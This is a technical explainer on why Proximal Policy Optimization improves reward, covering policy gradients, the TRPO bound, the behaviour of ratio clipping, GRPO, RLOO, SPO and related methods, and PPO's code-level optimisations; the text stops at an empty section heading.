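# Why PPO Improves Reward: Gradient Signal, Stabilisation Tricks and the Robustness of Gradient Ascent

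## Policy gradients and the theory behind PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a model by letting it act, scoring the results, and making the actions that scored well more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a simpler alternative to an older method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became a standard tool for training language models, first on human preferences and then on problems whose answers a program can check. Most accounts credit its success to a clipping rule meant to keep each new policy close to the previous one. The reason for staying close comes from a 2015 theorem about how far a policy can move before its estimated improvement becomes unreliable.

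### The policy gradient

A policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over actions given a state. For a simulated robot, the state is the position and speed of its joints, and an action is a set of torques. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next token. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the network has parameters $\theta$ is written $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. A rollout is one sampled episode or response, together with its reward. The goal of training is to raise $J(\theta)$, the expected total reward.

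Gradient ascent would do this by moving $\theta$ a little way along $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. There are two obstacles. The reward comes from a simulator or a grader that training cannot differentiate, and a change in the policy also changes which states it visits. The policy gradient theorem, which Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proves in full, gets round both:

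$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\Psi_t$ measures how well things went after action $a_t$, for instance by summing the rewards that followed. The proof relies on the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which converts a sum over all possible actions into an average over the actions that the policy samples. The right-hand side contains no derivative of the reward or of the environment, so an algorithm can estimate it from rollouts alone.

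A policy with one state and two actions, A and B, illustrates the formula. Each action has one parameter, and a softmax turns the two parameters into probabilities, so that $\pi(A)=e^{\theta_A}/(e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B})$. Both parameters start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. If the policy samples A, the gradient of $\log\pi(A)$ is $+0.5$ for $\theta_A$ and $-0.5$ for $\theta_B$. Multiplying this gradient by the reward of 1 and taking a step of size 1 moves the parameters to 0.5 and −0.5, which raises the probability of A to 0.73. If the policy samples B instead, the reward of 0 leaves the parameters unchanged. The two actions are equally likely, so the average update is $(0.25,-0.25)$, which equals the gradient of the expected reward.

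### Baselines and advantages

Adding 10 to both rewards, so that A earns 11 and B earns 10, changes neither the better action nor the true gradient, but it makes single-sample gradient estimates vary much more. Sampling A gives $(5.5,-5.5)$. Sampling B gives $(-5,5)$, and a step of size 1 along it would reduce the probability of A, the better action, to nearly zero. The average is still $(0.25,-0.25)$, but estimating it accurately would take a large batch.

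The remedy is to subtract a baseline, a reference value $b(s)$ that may depend on the state but not on the action. Its expected contribution to the gradient is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant vanishes:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

With a baseline of 10.5, the average reward, sampling A gives $0.5\times(0.5,-0.5)$ and sampling B gives $-0.5\times(-0.5,0.5)$. Both equal $(0.25,-0.25)$, so in this toy case every sample yields the exact gradient. The log-probability gradient is now multiplied by the advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and $V(s)$ is the policy's average from that state. In general, the advantage gives almost the lowest noise of any choice of $\Psi_t$.

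Nobody knows the true advantage during training, so the algorithm has to estimate it. PPO trains a second network, the value network or critic, to predict $V(s)$, and blends its predictions with the rewards observed. The usual recipe is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, built from one-step prediction errors:

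$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of distant rewards, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate is $\delta_t$ alone, which has little noise but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda=1$ it is the total observed (discounted) reward minus $V(s_t)$, which is much noisier, but the critic's errors don't bias the gradient. Averaging over more samples reduces the gradient's noise but not its bias. The GAE paper calls bias more pernicious because it can lead training to a poor solution that is not even a local optimum.

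### Reusing a batch

Rollouts are expensive. A simulator has to run, or a language model has to write out thousands of tokens, and it is wasteful to take one gradient step and throw the results away. But the formula averages over actions sampled from the current policy, and after a single step the batch already belongs to an older one. The standard correction is to weight each sample by its importance ratio,

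$$w_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that did the sampling. In the first two-action example the probability of A went from 0.5 to 0.73. Its ratio is then 1.46, since the new policy would choose A about 1.46 times as often as the old one did.

One ratio per action is not the whole correction, though. The chance of reaching step $t$ depends on every earlier action too. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, write out the exact gradient, and it contains the product of all the ratios from the start of the episode up to step $t$. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiplies to nearly 14,000, so a few samples would swamp the rest. The exact gradient also needs the advantages of the current policy, which old rollouts cannot supply. PPO keeps only the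 ratio of the action at hand and leaves the advantages as they stood at sampling time. What it works with is a surrogate objective, a stand-in for true expected reward on a fixed batch:

$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[w_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t\big]$$

The surrogate weights states by how often the old policy visited them. If a walking robot's policy shifts toward longer strides, the robot will spend its time in postures that are rare in the batch, and the surrogate doesn't correct for this change. With exact advantages, the surrogate and the true expected reward have the same gradient at the sampling policy, so a small enough step that raises one also raises the other. The gradients diverge farther from the sampling policy, but Döring and colleagues prove, under standard smoothness assumptions, that the error in the surrogate's gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance between the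 current parameters and the sampling ones. The trust region is the region where the surrogate is still reasonably accurate.

### The bound behind TRPO

How small is small enough? Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, gave an answer, extending a result that Kakade and Langford had published in 2002 for a narrower class of policies. Their measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions coincide and grows as they separate. For any old policy $\pi$ and new policy $\pi'$,

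$$J(\pi')\;\ge\;L_\pi(\pi')-C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $L_\pi(\pi')$ is the exact surrogate plus the old policy's expected reward, so it equals $J(\pi)$ when $\pi'=\pi$, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The proof runs the two policies side by side so that they choose the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at each step. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement and misses only the effects of a second, so its error is of order $\alpha^2$. This error can be bounded using the KL divergence, because the squared total variation distance between two distributions is never larger than their KL divergence.

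The bound implies monotonic improvement because its right-hand side equals the true expected reward for the old policy and is at most the true expected reward for any other policy. A new policy that raises the right-hand side must therefore raise the true reward by at least as much, so the true reward never decreases over a sequence of such updates. The argument assumes that the algorithm has exact advantages for every state and action and can evaluate the largest KL divergence over all states, including those no rollout has visited.

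The constant $C$ is a problem because it is so large. With a discount of 0.99 and advantages no larger than 1, it is 39,600. If the KL divergence between the old and new policies is 0.01 in the state where they differ most, the penalty is 396. The surrogate could not rise by more than 100 even if the new policy gained a full unit of advantage in every state, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement for a step of that size. Schulman and colleagues used 0.01 as the limit in their TRPO robot experiments, and they applied it only to the average over states, so the largest divergence could have been higher.

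They were open about the gap. The algorithm that they ran, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), departs from the theorem in several ways:

- It replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the KL divergence, because the penalty in the theorem would make the steps prohibitively small.
- It limits the mean KL divergence over the states in the batch, because the maximum over all states gives too many constraints to solve.
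- It uses estimated advantages, whose errors the proof leaves out.
- It solves the resulting problem only approximately, with a linear model of the surrogate and a quadratic model of the KL divergence.

On cart-pole, a small balancing task and the only one where the maximum was tractable, training with the stricter limit was somewhat slower and reached a similar result. Later theory partly justified the second departure. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a bound that penalises average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) used a bound of this kind to show how much reward a TRPO-style step can lose at worst, which is a weaker guarantee than one of improvement. The original bound is still used as a justification. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) restates it to explain why controlled steps on the surrogate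 improve a language model agent.

### PPO's objective and training loop

TRPO needs second-order information about the KL divergence and a line search at every update. PPO drops both and changes the objective, so that ordinary gradient steps will do:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(w_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

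The function $\mathrm{clip}$ limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that the expression inside the brackets equals $\min(w\hat A,\ \hat A+\epsilon|\hat A|)$, which makes it easier to see that each sample's contribution has a ceiling. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a sample with advantage 2 can contribute at most 2.4, at a ratio of 1.2, and a sample with advantage −2 can contribute at most −1.6, at a ratio of 0.8. Beyond those ratios, the sample's term is flat and its gradient is zero. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, for example because a good action has become less probable, the sample keeps its full gradient and can pull the policy back. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move the ratio further, but it doesn't strictly limit how far the ratio can move.

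Training repeats the following loop:

1. Run the current policy, usually in several copies of the environment at once, and store the states, actions, rewards and action probabilities.
2. Estimate the advantage of every stored action with GAE.
3. Shuffle the stored samples, split them into minibatches, and take one gradient step on each. Go through the whole batch several times; each pass is an epoch.
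4. Discard the data, make the updated policy the new sampling policy, and start again.

With a batch of 2,000 samples, minibatches of 50 and ten epochs, step 3 makes 400 updates. The critic trains alongside the policy by minimising the squared error of its predictions. Many versions also add a small bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore.

At the first of those updates every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and the step is an ordinary policy gradient step. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (Tomar, Shani and colleagues, 2020) points out that a KL penalty also has no effect on the first step, because its gradient is zero when the two policies are identical.

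The original evidence for clipping came from such a setting, with many updates per batch. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues trained on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74. The surrogate with neither averaged −0.39, though the average is negative only because of one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. This is good evidence that reusing a batch without restraint can severely harm performance. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because a restraint can help without keeping the policy inside the region the theorem describes.

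### GRPO and RLOO

When PPO trains a language model, the critic is typically a network about as large as the model, and it has to predict the final reward from partial responses. Two widely used methods derived from PPO remove the critic. They sample several responses to the same prompt and use the group's rewards as the baseline.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a model for mathematics. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, every token of response $i$ gets the advantage

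$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and the rest is PPO's clipped objective, token by token. GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty that ties the model to a frozen reference copy. This penalty is separate from the trust region: it limits how far the model drifts from its starting point over a stretch of training, whereas the trust region concerns the distance from the policy that sampled the latest batch. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 responses per question and made a single update per batch, so the clipping in its objective had nothing to act on.

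REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) takes its name from REINFORCE, the oldest policy gradient algorithm. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought it to language model training. They treat the whole response as one action and do without importance ratios and clipping. The baseline for each of $k$ responses is the mean reward of the others:

$$\hat A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$$

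Leaving out the response's own reward makes the baseline independent of the action, so it adds no bias.

RLOO's advantage is exactly $k/(k-1)$ times the difference between a response's reward and the mean reward of the whole group. Apart from that constant, GRPO differs only in dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the correct response an advantage of 1 and the others −0.33, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. If two of the four are correct, RLOO gives ±0.67 and GRPO ±1. GRPO's advantages are 1.73 times RLOO's in the first group but only 1.5 times in the second, so GRPO puts extra weight on prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. When all the responses earn the same reward, that prompt's rewards provide no learning signal under either method.

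### Where practice leaves the theory

Actual PPO runs largely fail to meet the conditions of the 2015 theorem. The theorem requires exact advantages, but *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found that critics on a simulated walking task were off by about 50% from the true values, and that the gradient estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient. The theorem also requires a limit on the KL divergence in every state. PPO does not impose this limit in any state, and *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that even the ratios exceeded the clipping bound. Finally, the theorem requires each update to raise the surrogate by more than a penalty, which TRPO had already dropped because it was too large.

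The agents in these experiments still kept gaining reward, which is possible because the bound is a sufficient condition for improvement but not a necessary one. But since the guarantee's conditions did not hold, it cannot explain why reward went up.

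## What the clipping rule does and does not enforce

Clipping only removes the incentive to push a ratio past its bound, so where the ratio ends up depends mostly on things the rule does not control, above all the size of the steps.

### The gradient of one sample

Each sample's term in the objective, $\min(w\hat A,\ \hat A+\epsilon|\hat A|)$, has zero gradient once it reaches its ceiling. Below the ceiling the gradient is that of $w\hat A$, and the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ puts it in the usual form:

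$$\nabla_\theta\min\big(w\hat A,\ \hat A+\epsilon|\hat A|\big)=\begin{cases}w\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)&\text{if } w\hat A<\hat A+\epsilon|\hat A|\\[2pt]0&\text{if } w\hat A>\hat A+\epsilon|\hat A|\end{cases}$$

So a sample has either its ordinary policy gradient, weighted by the ratio, or none at all. Which one applies depends on the sign of the advantage and the position of the ratio:

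| | Ratio below $1-\epsilon$ | Ratio inside the bounds | Ratio above $1+\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Ordinary gradient: raises the probability | Ordinary gradient: raises the probability | Zero |
| Negative advantage | Zero | Ordinary gradient: lowers the probability | Ordinary gradient: lowers the probability |

A sample's gradient does not fade as its probability ratio approaches the clipping bound. Once the ratio overshoots the bound, the gradient is zero rather than reversed, so the sample does nothing to bring the ratio back.

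### Overshooting in one step

In a simple example, a policy has two actions and a single parameter, a logit $z$, so that $\pi(A)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z=0$ both actions have probability 0.5. The batch contains one sample of action A with an advantage of +1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. While $w$ is inside the bound, the derivative of the clipped term with respect to $z$ is $w\,(1-\pi(A))$, which is 0.5 at the start.

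A step of size 2 moves $z$ to 1. This raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.73 and the ratio to 1.46, far above the clipping threshold of 1.2. The gradient is then zero, so further epochs on this batch leave the probability at 0.73.

With steps of size 0.2, the first four steps raise the ratio to 1.05, 1.10, 1.15 and just under 1.20. The sample is still inside the bound, so a fifth step raises the ratio to 1.24, where it stops. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then 0.03, compared with 0.12 after the single large step. Both cases use the same data, objective and $\epsilon$, and only the step size differs.

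A tighter bound would not have made the large step smaller, because clipping never affects the first step on a batch. Engstrom and colleagues conclude more generally that how far the policy moves depends on how steep the surrogate is and how the optimiser climbs it, and that the policy can end up arbitrarily far from the trust region.

### Drifting out in small steps

Small steps solve the problem only when the batch has one sample. In a larger batch, all the samples share a network, so a step that suits one sample also changes the ratios of the others. As Tomar and colleagues point out, PPO averages the gradient over the batch, so the policy keeps changing even for samples whose own gradient is zero.

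Adding a second state to the two-action example shows this. Suppose the logit is $z$ in the first state and $z/2$ in the second, and the batch holds one sample of A from each, both with an advantage of +1. The first ratio rises faster and reaches 1.2 at $z=0.41$, where that sample's gradient becomes zero. The second ratio is then only 1.10, so even with infinitely small steps, the second sample's gradient keeps pushing $z$ upward until $z=0.81$, where the first ratio is 1.38.

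Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove the general result that if the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that moves an out-of-bounds ratio further out, any sufficiently small step along it will do so. They checked a million samples on benchmark tasks, and the condition held for 25 to 45% of the samples, depending on the task. Momentum can also push a ratio further out. PPO usually runs with Adam, which averages recent gradients, so a ratio can keep moving after its own gradient has disappeared. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANO*, call the region beyond the bound a "dead zone" in which the ratio drifts without correction.

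Sharing a network can also keep ratios within the bounds. Suppose the same action in the same state gets a positive advantage in one rollout and a negative one in another. Once the ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$, the first sample has no gradient, but the second still has its full gradient, which lowers the ratio. Liu proves that in this case the best ratio for the combined objective lies within the bounds. For example, with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and equal numbers of +2 and −1 advantages, the objective rises up to a ratio of 1.2 and falls beyond it. States rarely repeat exactly in a robot simulation, but similar states have much the same effect because they share the network. This may be why the clipped objective for a whole batch can have a peak even though each sample's term is flat past its bound. When Schulman and colleagues plotted the objective along the direction of the first update on Hopper,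 a one-legged simulated robot, it peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02.

### Measured ratios and KL divergences

Engstrom and colleagues measured the ratios and KL divergences during training on Humanoid, a task in which a simulated human figure learns to walk. They compared tuned runs of TRPO, standard PPO, and PPO without its code-level optimisations. These optimisations, such as reward scaling and learning-rate annealing (lowering the learning rate during training), appear in PPO implementations but are not part of its core objective. In both versions of PPO, the largest ratio in a batch repeatedly exceeded $1+\epsilon$, but the mean KL divergence stayed below the limit of 0.07 that they had set for TRPO. Measurements on states not used in the update were similar.

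The clipping rule alone did not determine how far the policy moved. The two versions of PPO have the same clipped objective, but without the code-level optimisations the KL divergence rose throughout training, whereas in standard PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Annealing would explain the fall, but the experiment removed several techniques at once, so it does not isolate the effect of annealing.

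Wang and colleagues found larger violations on Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, three other tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. More than 30% of ratios on these tasks were out of bounds at the end of an update, and the largest ratios exceeded 4 on every MuJoCo task they measured. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 7.88% of samples out of bounds on Atari games with the tighter bound of 0.1.

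Ratios above 4 can occur even when the KL divergence is small, because the KL divergence is an average over actions and the largest ratios tend to belong to actions that the old policy rarely took. Suppose a robot's policy draws a torque from a normal distribution and an update widens the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. The KL divergence is only 0.03, but about 12% of the ratios now exceed 1.2. A batch of 2,048 samples will usually contain a torque at least 3.3 standard deviations from the mean, where the ratio is 4.4 or more.

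Conversely, Wang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence in a state can be unbounded even when the sampled action's ratio is within bounds. If the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new one gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the first action's ratio is exactly 1 but the KL divergence is infinite. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, object that this is an extreme case built on a single sample. Over many samples the ratios measure how far the policy has moved, because the average total variation distance between the two policies is half the average of $|w-1|$. If every ratio were within 0.2 of 1, that distance would be at most 0.1. The objection is sound, but it helps PPO only if clipping keeps the ratios near 1 on average, which depends on the run.

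Clipping still affects how far the policy moves. When Wang and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to 0.6 or removed clipping, the largest ratios and KL divergences became much larger, and training failed. They list one learning rate, 0.0003, for their MuJoCo tasks. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for an unclipped version, and the best values were 5 to 7.5 times lower than for standard PPO. On Humanoid, the best rate was 0.00002 without clipping and 0.00015 with it. Other settings also differed, so clipping may not account for the whole gap. Still, both results would be consistent with clipping mainly allowing larger steps, so that an unclipped policy changes too much at PPO's usual learning rate but can train at a much lower one.

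### Objectives that pull the ratio back

An overshot ratio has no gradient to bring it back, and one remedy is to add one. Wang and colleagues did this by reversing the slope of the objective beyond the bound, which they call rollback, and far fewer ratios ended up out of range. Their final version, *Truly PPO*, instead applies a KL penalty once the KL divergence in a state passes a threshold and the sample's term in the objective has improved. It earned about 25% more reward than PPO on Walker2d and 15% more on Hopper, but slightly less on Swimmer. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) uses a different remedy, stopping the passes over a batch early.

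Xie and colleagues give a similar diagnosis. As more samples go past the bound and lose their gradients, the remaining ones can push the policy further out, and nothing corrects it. Their method, Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), replaces the clipped term with

$$w\hat A-\frac{|\hat A|}{2\epsilon}(w-1)^2$$

The derivative with respect to the ratio is $\hat A-|\hat A|(w-1)/\epsilon$. It is zero at $1+\epsilon$ for a positive advantage and at $1-\epsilon$ for a negative one, so each sample's term has a single peak, at its bound. In the two-action example, the derivative at a ratio of 1.46 is −1.31, while PPO's is zero. With steps of size 0.2, the ratio settles at 1.2.

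With steps of size 2, though, SPO also first moves the ratio to 1.46, because its penalty, like a KL penalty, has no effect on the first step. The next step takes the ratio back to 0.98, below where it started, and the one after that takes it to 1.48. The ratio keeps jumping back and forth because a restoring gradient corrects an overshoot only if the steps are small enough.

In their main test, Xie and colleagues trained three-layer and seven-layer policies on six MuJoCo tasks, with five random seeds each, and recorded the largest batch average of $|w-1|$ during training. They changed only the depth of the networks.

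| | PPO, 3 layers | SPO, 3 layers | PPO, 7 layers | SPO, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest average deviation | 0.16–0.23 on four tasks, over 2,500 on two | 0.07–0.18 | 113–4,019 | 0.16–0.19 |
| Tasks with the higher reward | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

SPO controlled the ratios in every case but did not always get more reward. With three layers, PPO did better on three of the four tasks where its ratios had stayed moderate. SPO had a clear advantage where PPO's ratios had exploded, which includes all of the seven-layer runs. The deeper networks used the same learning rate as the shallow ones, so the seven-layer results may partly reflect a rate that was too high. In a smaller test on Atari, SPO also trained an 18-layer image network well, while PPO did poorly even with a bound of 0.1.

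Xie and colleagues motivate SPO with a version of the improvement bound that penalises the average of $|w-1|$. At the usual discount of 0.99, the bound can guarantee improvement only if the average deviation is below about 0.01, even in the most favourable case. SPO's largest deviations were 7 to 19 times that limit, so the guarantee can't explain why it was stable at those points.

Zhang and colleagues later compared the methods in one shared codebase, again on six MuJoCo tasks with five seeds. With tuned settings, PPO scored 0.919 and SPO 0.925, where 1 is an expert agent's score. The difference is well within the margin of error. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut PPO's score by 54.5% and SPO's by 6.6%. SPO's tighter control of the ratios therefore mattered little at a well-chosen learning rate but a lot at one that was too high, which supports the view that limiting the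 ratio and taking small steps are partly interchangeable.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, ANO, lost only 0.9% in the same test. Like SPO, ANO pulls overshot ratios back, but it limits the pull and weakens it for the most extreme ratios. SPO's pull grows without limit, so one extreme sample can dominate a batch's gradient. Zhang and colleagues took the idea of discounting extreme samples from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable despite a few outliers.

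### Clipping as a filter for extreme samples

Robust statistics is also the basis of a rival account of PPO's clipping rule. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) argue that clipping helps mainly by keeping extreme samples out of the average, and only secondarily by keeping the policy close to the one that collected the data. In a heavy-tailed distribution, values far from the typical one are much more common than in a normal distribution, so the average is unreliable because a single extreme value can outweigh all the others.

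They measured this with kurtosis, which divides the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean by the square of the variance, and so rises steeply when a few values are extreme. They applied it to the sizes of single-sample gradients on eight MuJoCo tasks, with 30 seeds, and separated two sources:

- On the first step after sampling, when every ratio is 1, the gradients grew more heavy-tailed as training went on. The cause was the advantages, mostly the negative ones. When Garg and colleagues divided the gradients by the advantages, the heavy tails disappeared.
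- On later steps with the same batch, the policy's gradients became more heavy-tailed still, and so did the ratios. Dividing by the ratios removed this increase.

The second finding is expected when actions are normally distributed. In the example of the widened torque distribution, the KL divergence is only 0.03, but the ratios are so heavy-tailed that their fourth moment is infinite. A policy can therefore be close to the old one on average and still produce ratios that make a gradient estimate unreliable.

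Garg and colleagues then recomputed the gradients from an unclipped run while adding PPO's techniques one at a time. Reusing the batch had made the gradients heavier-tailed, and ratio clipping offset much of that increase. Ratio clipping does not target extreme advantages and had no effect on them. When they limited the size of negative advantages directly, with a threshold tuned for each of the eight tasks, reward improved on five.

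If filtering is the main benefit, another filter should be able to replace clipping. Garg and colleagues used the geometric median of means. They split each minibatch into eight blocks, averaged the gradient within each block, and took the point with the smallest total distance to the eight averages. If seven blocks gave a value of 1 and an extreme sample drove the eighth to 50, the ordinary mean would be about 7 but the median would still be 1. With this estimator, they could switch off ratio clipping, clipping of the critic's loss and clipping of the gradient's size. Reward did not exceed standard PPO's, but it came close on seven of the eight tasks and was well above that of the version with neither clipping nor the estimator. The result shows that a robust average can replace clipping in these tasks, but it does not show that clipping itself works as a robust average.

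The learning rate also complicates this comparison. Garg and colleagues tuned it separately for each method and chose 0.00008 for both unclipped versions, against 0.0003 for PPO. At the lower rate, the plain unclipped version kept its mean KL divergence low on all eight tasks, even with ten epochs per batch and no rule to keep the policy close to the previous one. This is consistent with Engstrom and colleagues' view that the step size is mainly what enforces the trust region.

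The best evidence for the filtering account comes from training this unclipped version for more epochs, first 20 and then 30. The mean KL divergence remained bounded, but the ratios became more heavy-tailed, reward fell, and training became unstable at 30 epochs. Something other than the average distance between policies therefore caused the decline. Extreme ratios are a plausible cause, but more epochs also mean more steps on outdated advantages and more fitting to the noise in one batch. The experiment does not separate these effects.

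The table of gradients also shows that PPO's clipping removes only some of the samples with out-of-range ratios. For example, a sample with a negative advantage and a ratio of 4 keeps its gradient, at four times the usual weight. A stricter rule would remove every out-of-range sample, whatever its advantage. Wang and colleagues tested this rule by dropping the outer minimum from PPO's objective, and it failed on all of their MuJoCo tasks. The stricter rule also removes the gradients that would make a good action more likely when it has become too rare, or a bad action less likely when it has become too common.

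## Code-level optimisations and the ablation evidence

The size of the policy's steps in PPO depends largely on code other than the clipping rule, and the PPO paper barely mentions much of what that code does. Engstrom and colleagues compared the paper with the standard implementation, in OpenAI's Baselines code repository, and listed nine extra techniques. They then ran ablations, in which they removed several of these techniques, and clipping itself, to see how much the results depended on each.

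### The nine techniques

Reward scaling divides each reward by a running estimate of how much the total reward varies:

1. Before training, set a running total $R_0$ to 0 and start a record that tracks a standard deviation.
2. When the reward $r_t$ arrives, discount the running total and add the reward: $R_t=\gamma R_{t-1}+r_t$.
3. Add $R_t$ to the record.
4. Divide $r_t$ by the standard deviation of all the totals recorded so far, and give PPO the result in place of $r_t$.

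If a designer made every reward ten times larger, the totals and their standard deviation would also grow tenfold, so PPO would receive the same numbers as before. The procedure does not subtract the mean, because that could change the task. A walking robot that earns 1 for every step it stays upright would earn 0 after the subtraction, so it would have no reason to avoid falling.

Reward scaling probably helps mainly through the critic. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Huang et al., ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a catalogue of the Baselines code, notes that the code also normalises the advantages in each minibatch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This cancels the scale of the rewards out of the policy's gradient, but the scale remains in the critic's targets. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever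 the size of the gradient, so a critic that starts out predicting values near 0 needs far more updates to reach targets in the hundreds than targets near 1. Its advantage estimates are poor until it reaches them.

Reward clipping limits the scaled rewards to a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10, so that one extreme reward can't dominate a batch, but the agent then can't distinguish between rewards beyond the limit.

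Value clipping applies PPO's own rule to the critic. Instead of the plain squared error, the critic minimises

$$L^V=\max\Big[(V-V_{\text{targ}})^2,\ \big(\mathrm{clip}(V,\,V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\,V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon)-V_{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big]$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is its previous prediction for the same state. If that prediction was 1, the target is 2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the gradient disappears once the new prediction passes 1.2. The aim is to stop the critic from chasing one noisy batch. But $\epsilon$ is in units of reward, so the rule's strictness depends on the reward scale. A limit of 0.2 is moderate when values are around 1, and it nearly freezes the critic when they run into the hundreds.

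Observation normalisation uses running statistics to shift and rescale each input to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so without normalisation a joint velocity in the tens would cause much larger weight changes than a joint angle of a fraction of a radian. Observation clipping then limits the normalised inputs, usually to between −10 and 10. For Atari, the code divides pixel values by 255 to bring them between 0 and 1. In the ICLR Blog Track catalogue, Huang and colleagues report that the KL divergence exploded at the first policy update when they left this scaling out. They call the evidence anecdotal, but it fits the fact that PPO's ratio clipping has no effect on the first gradient step.

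Orthogonal initialisation with layer scaling sets the starting weights. An orthogonal weight matrix has perpendicular rows or columns of equal length, which helps signals keep their size as they pass through the layers. Baselines multiplies the matrices by $\sqrt2$ in the hidden layers, by 1 in the critic's last layer and by 0.01 in the policy's last layer, so the untrained policy has nearly the same distribution of actions in every state, centred on zero. The hidden layers use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) as their activation function, which keeps every unit's output between −1 and 1, even for extreme inputs.

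Learning-rate annealing lowers Adam's learning rate linearly from 0.0003 to 0 in the MuJoCo settings. This could matter partly because policies tend to become less random as they learn. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ by $\delta$ produces a KL divergence of $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so a shift of 0.1 gives 0.005 when $\sigma$ is 1 but 0.08 when $\sigma$ is 0.25. The gradient also grows as $\sigma$ falls. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) gives an example in which a single step moves a normal policy into a region without reward, and clipping does not bring it back. A constant learning rate can therefore change the policy more and more with each update, which may be why the KL divergence kept rising in Engstrom and colleagues' runs without these techniques.

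Global gradient clipping shrinks the combined gradient of the policy and critic to length 0.5 whenever it is longer than that. A gradient of length 5, for example, keeps its direction but becomes ten times shorter. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, so shrinking every gradient equally would change almost nothing. Clipping matters when one minibatch produces an unusually large gradient.

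### Sixteen configurations

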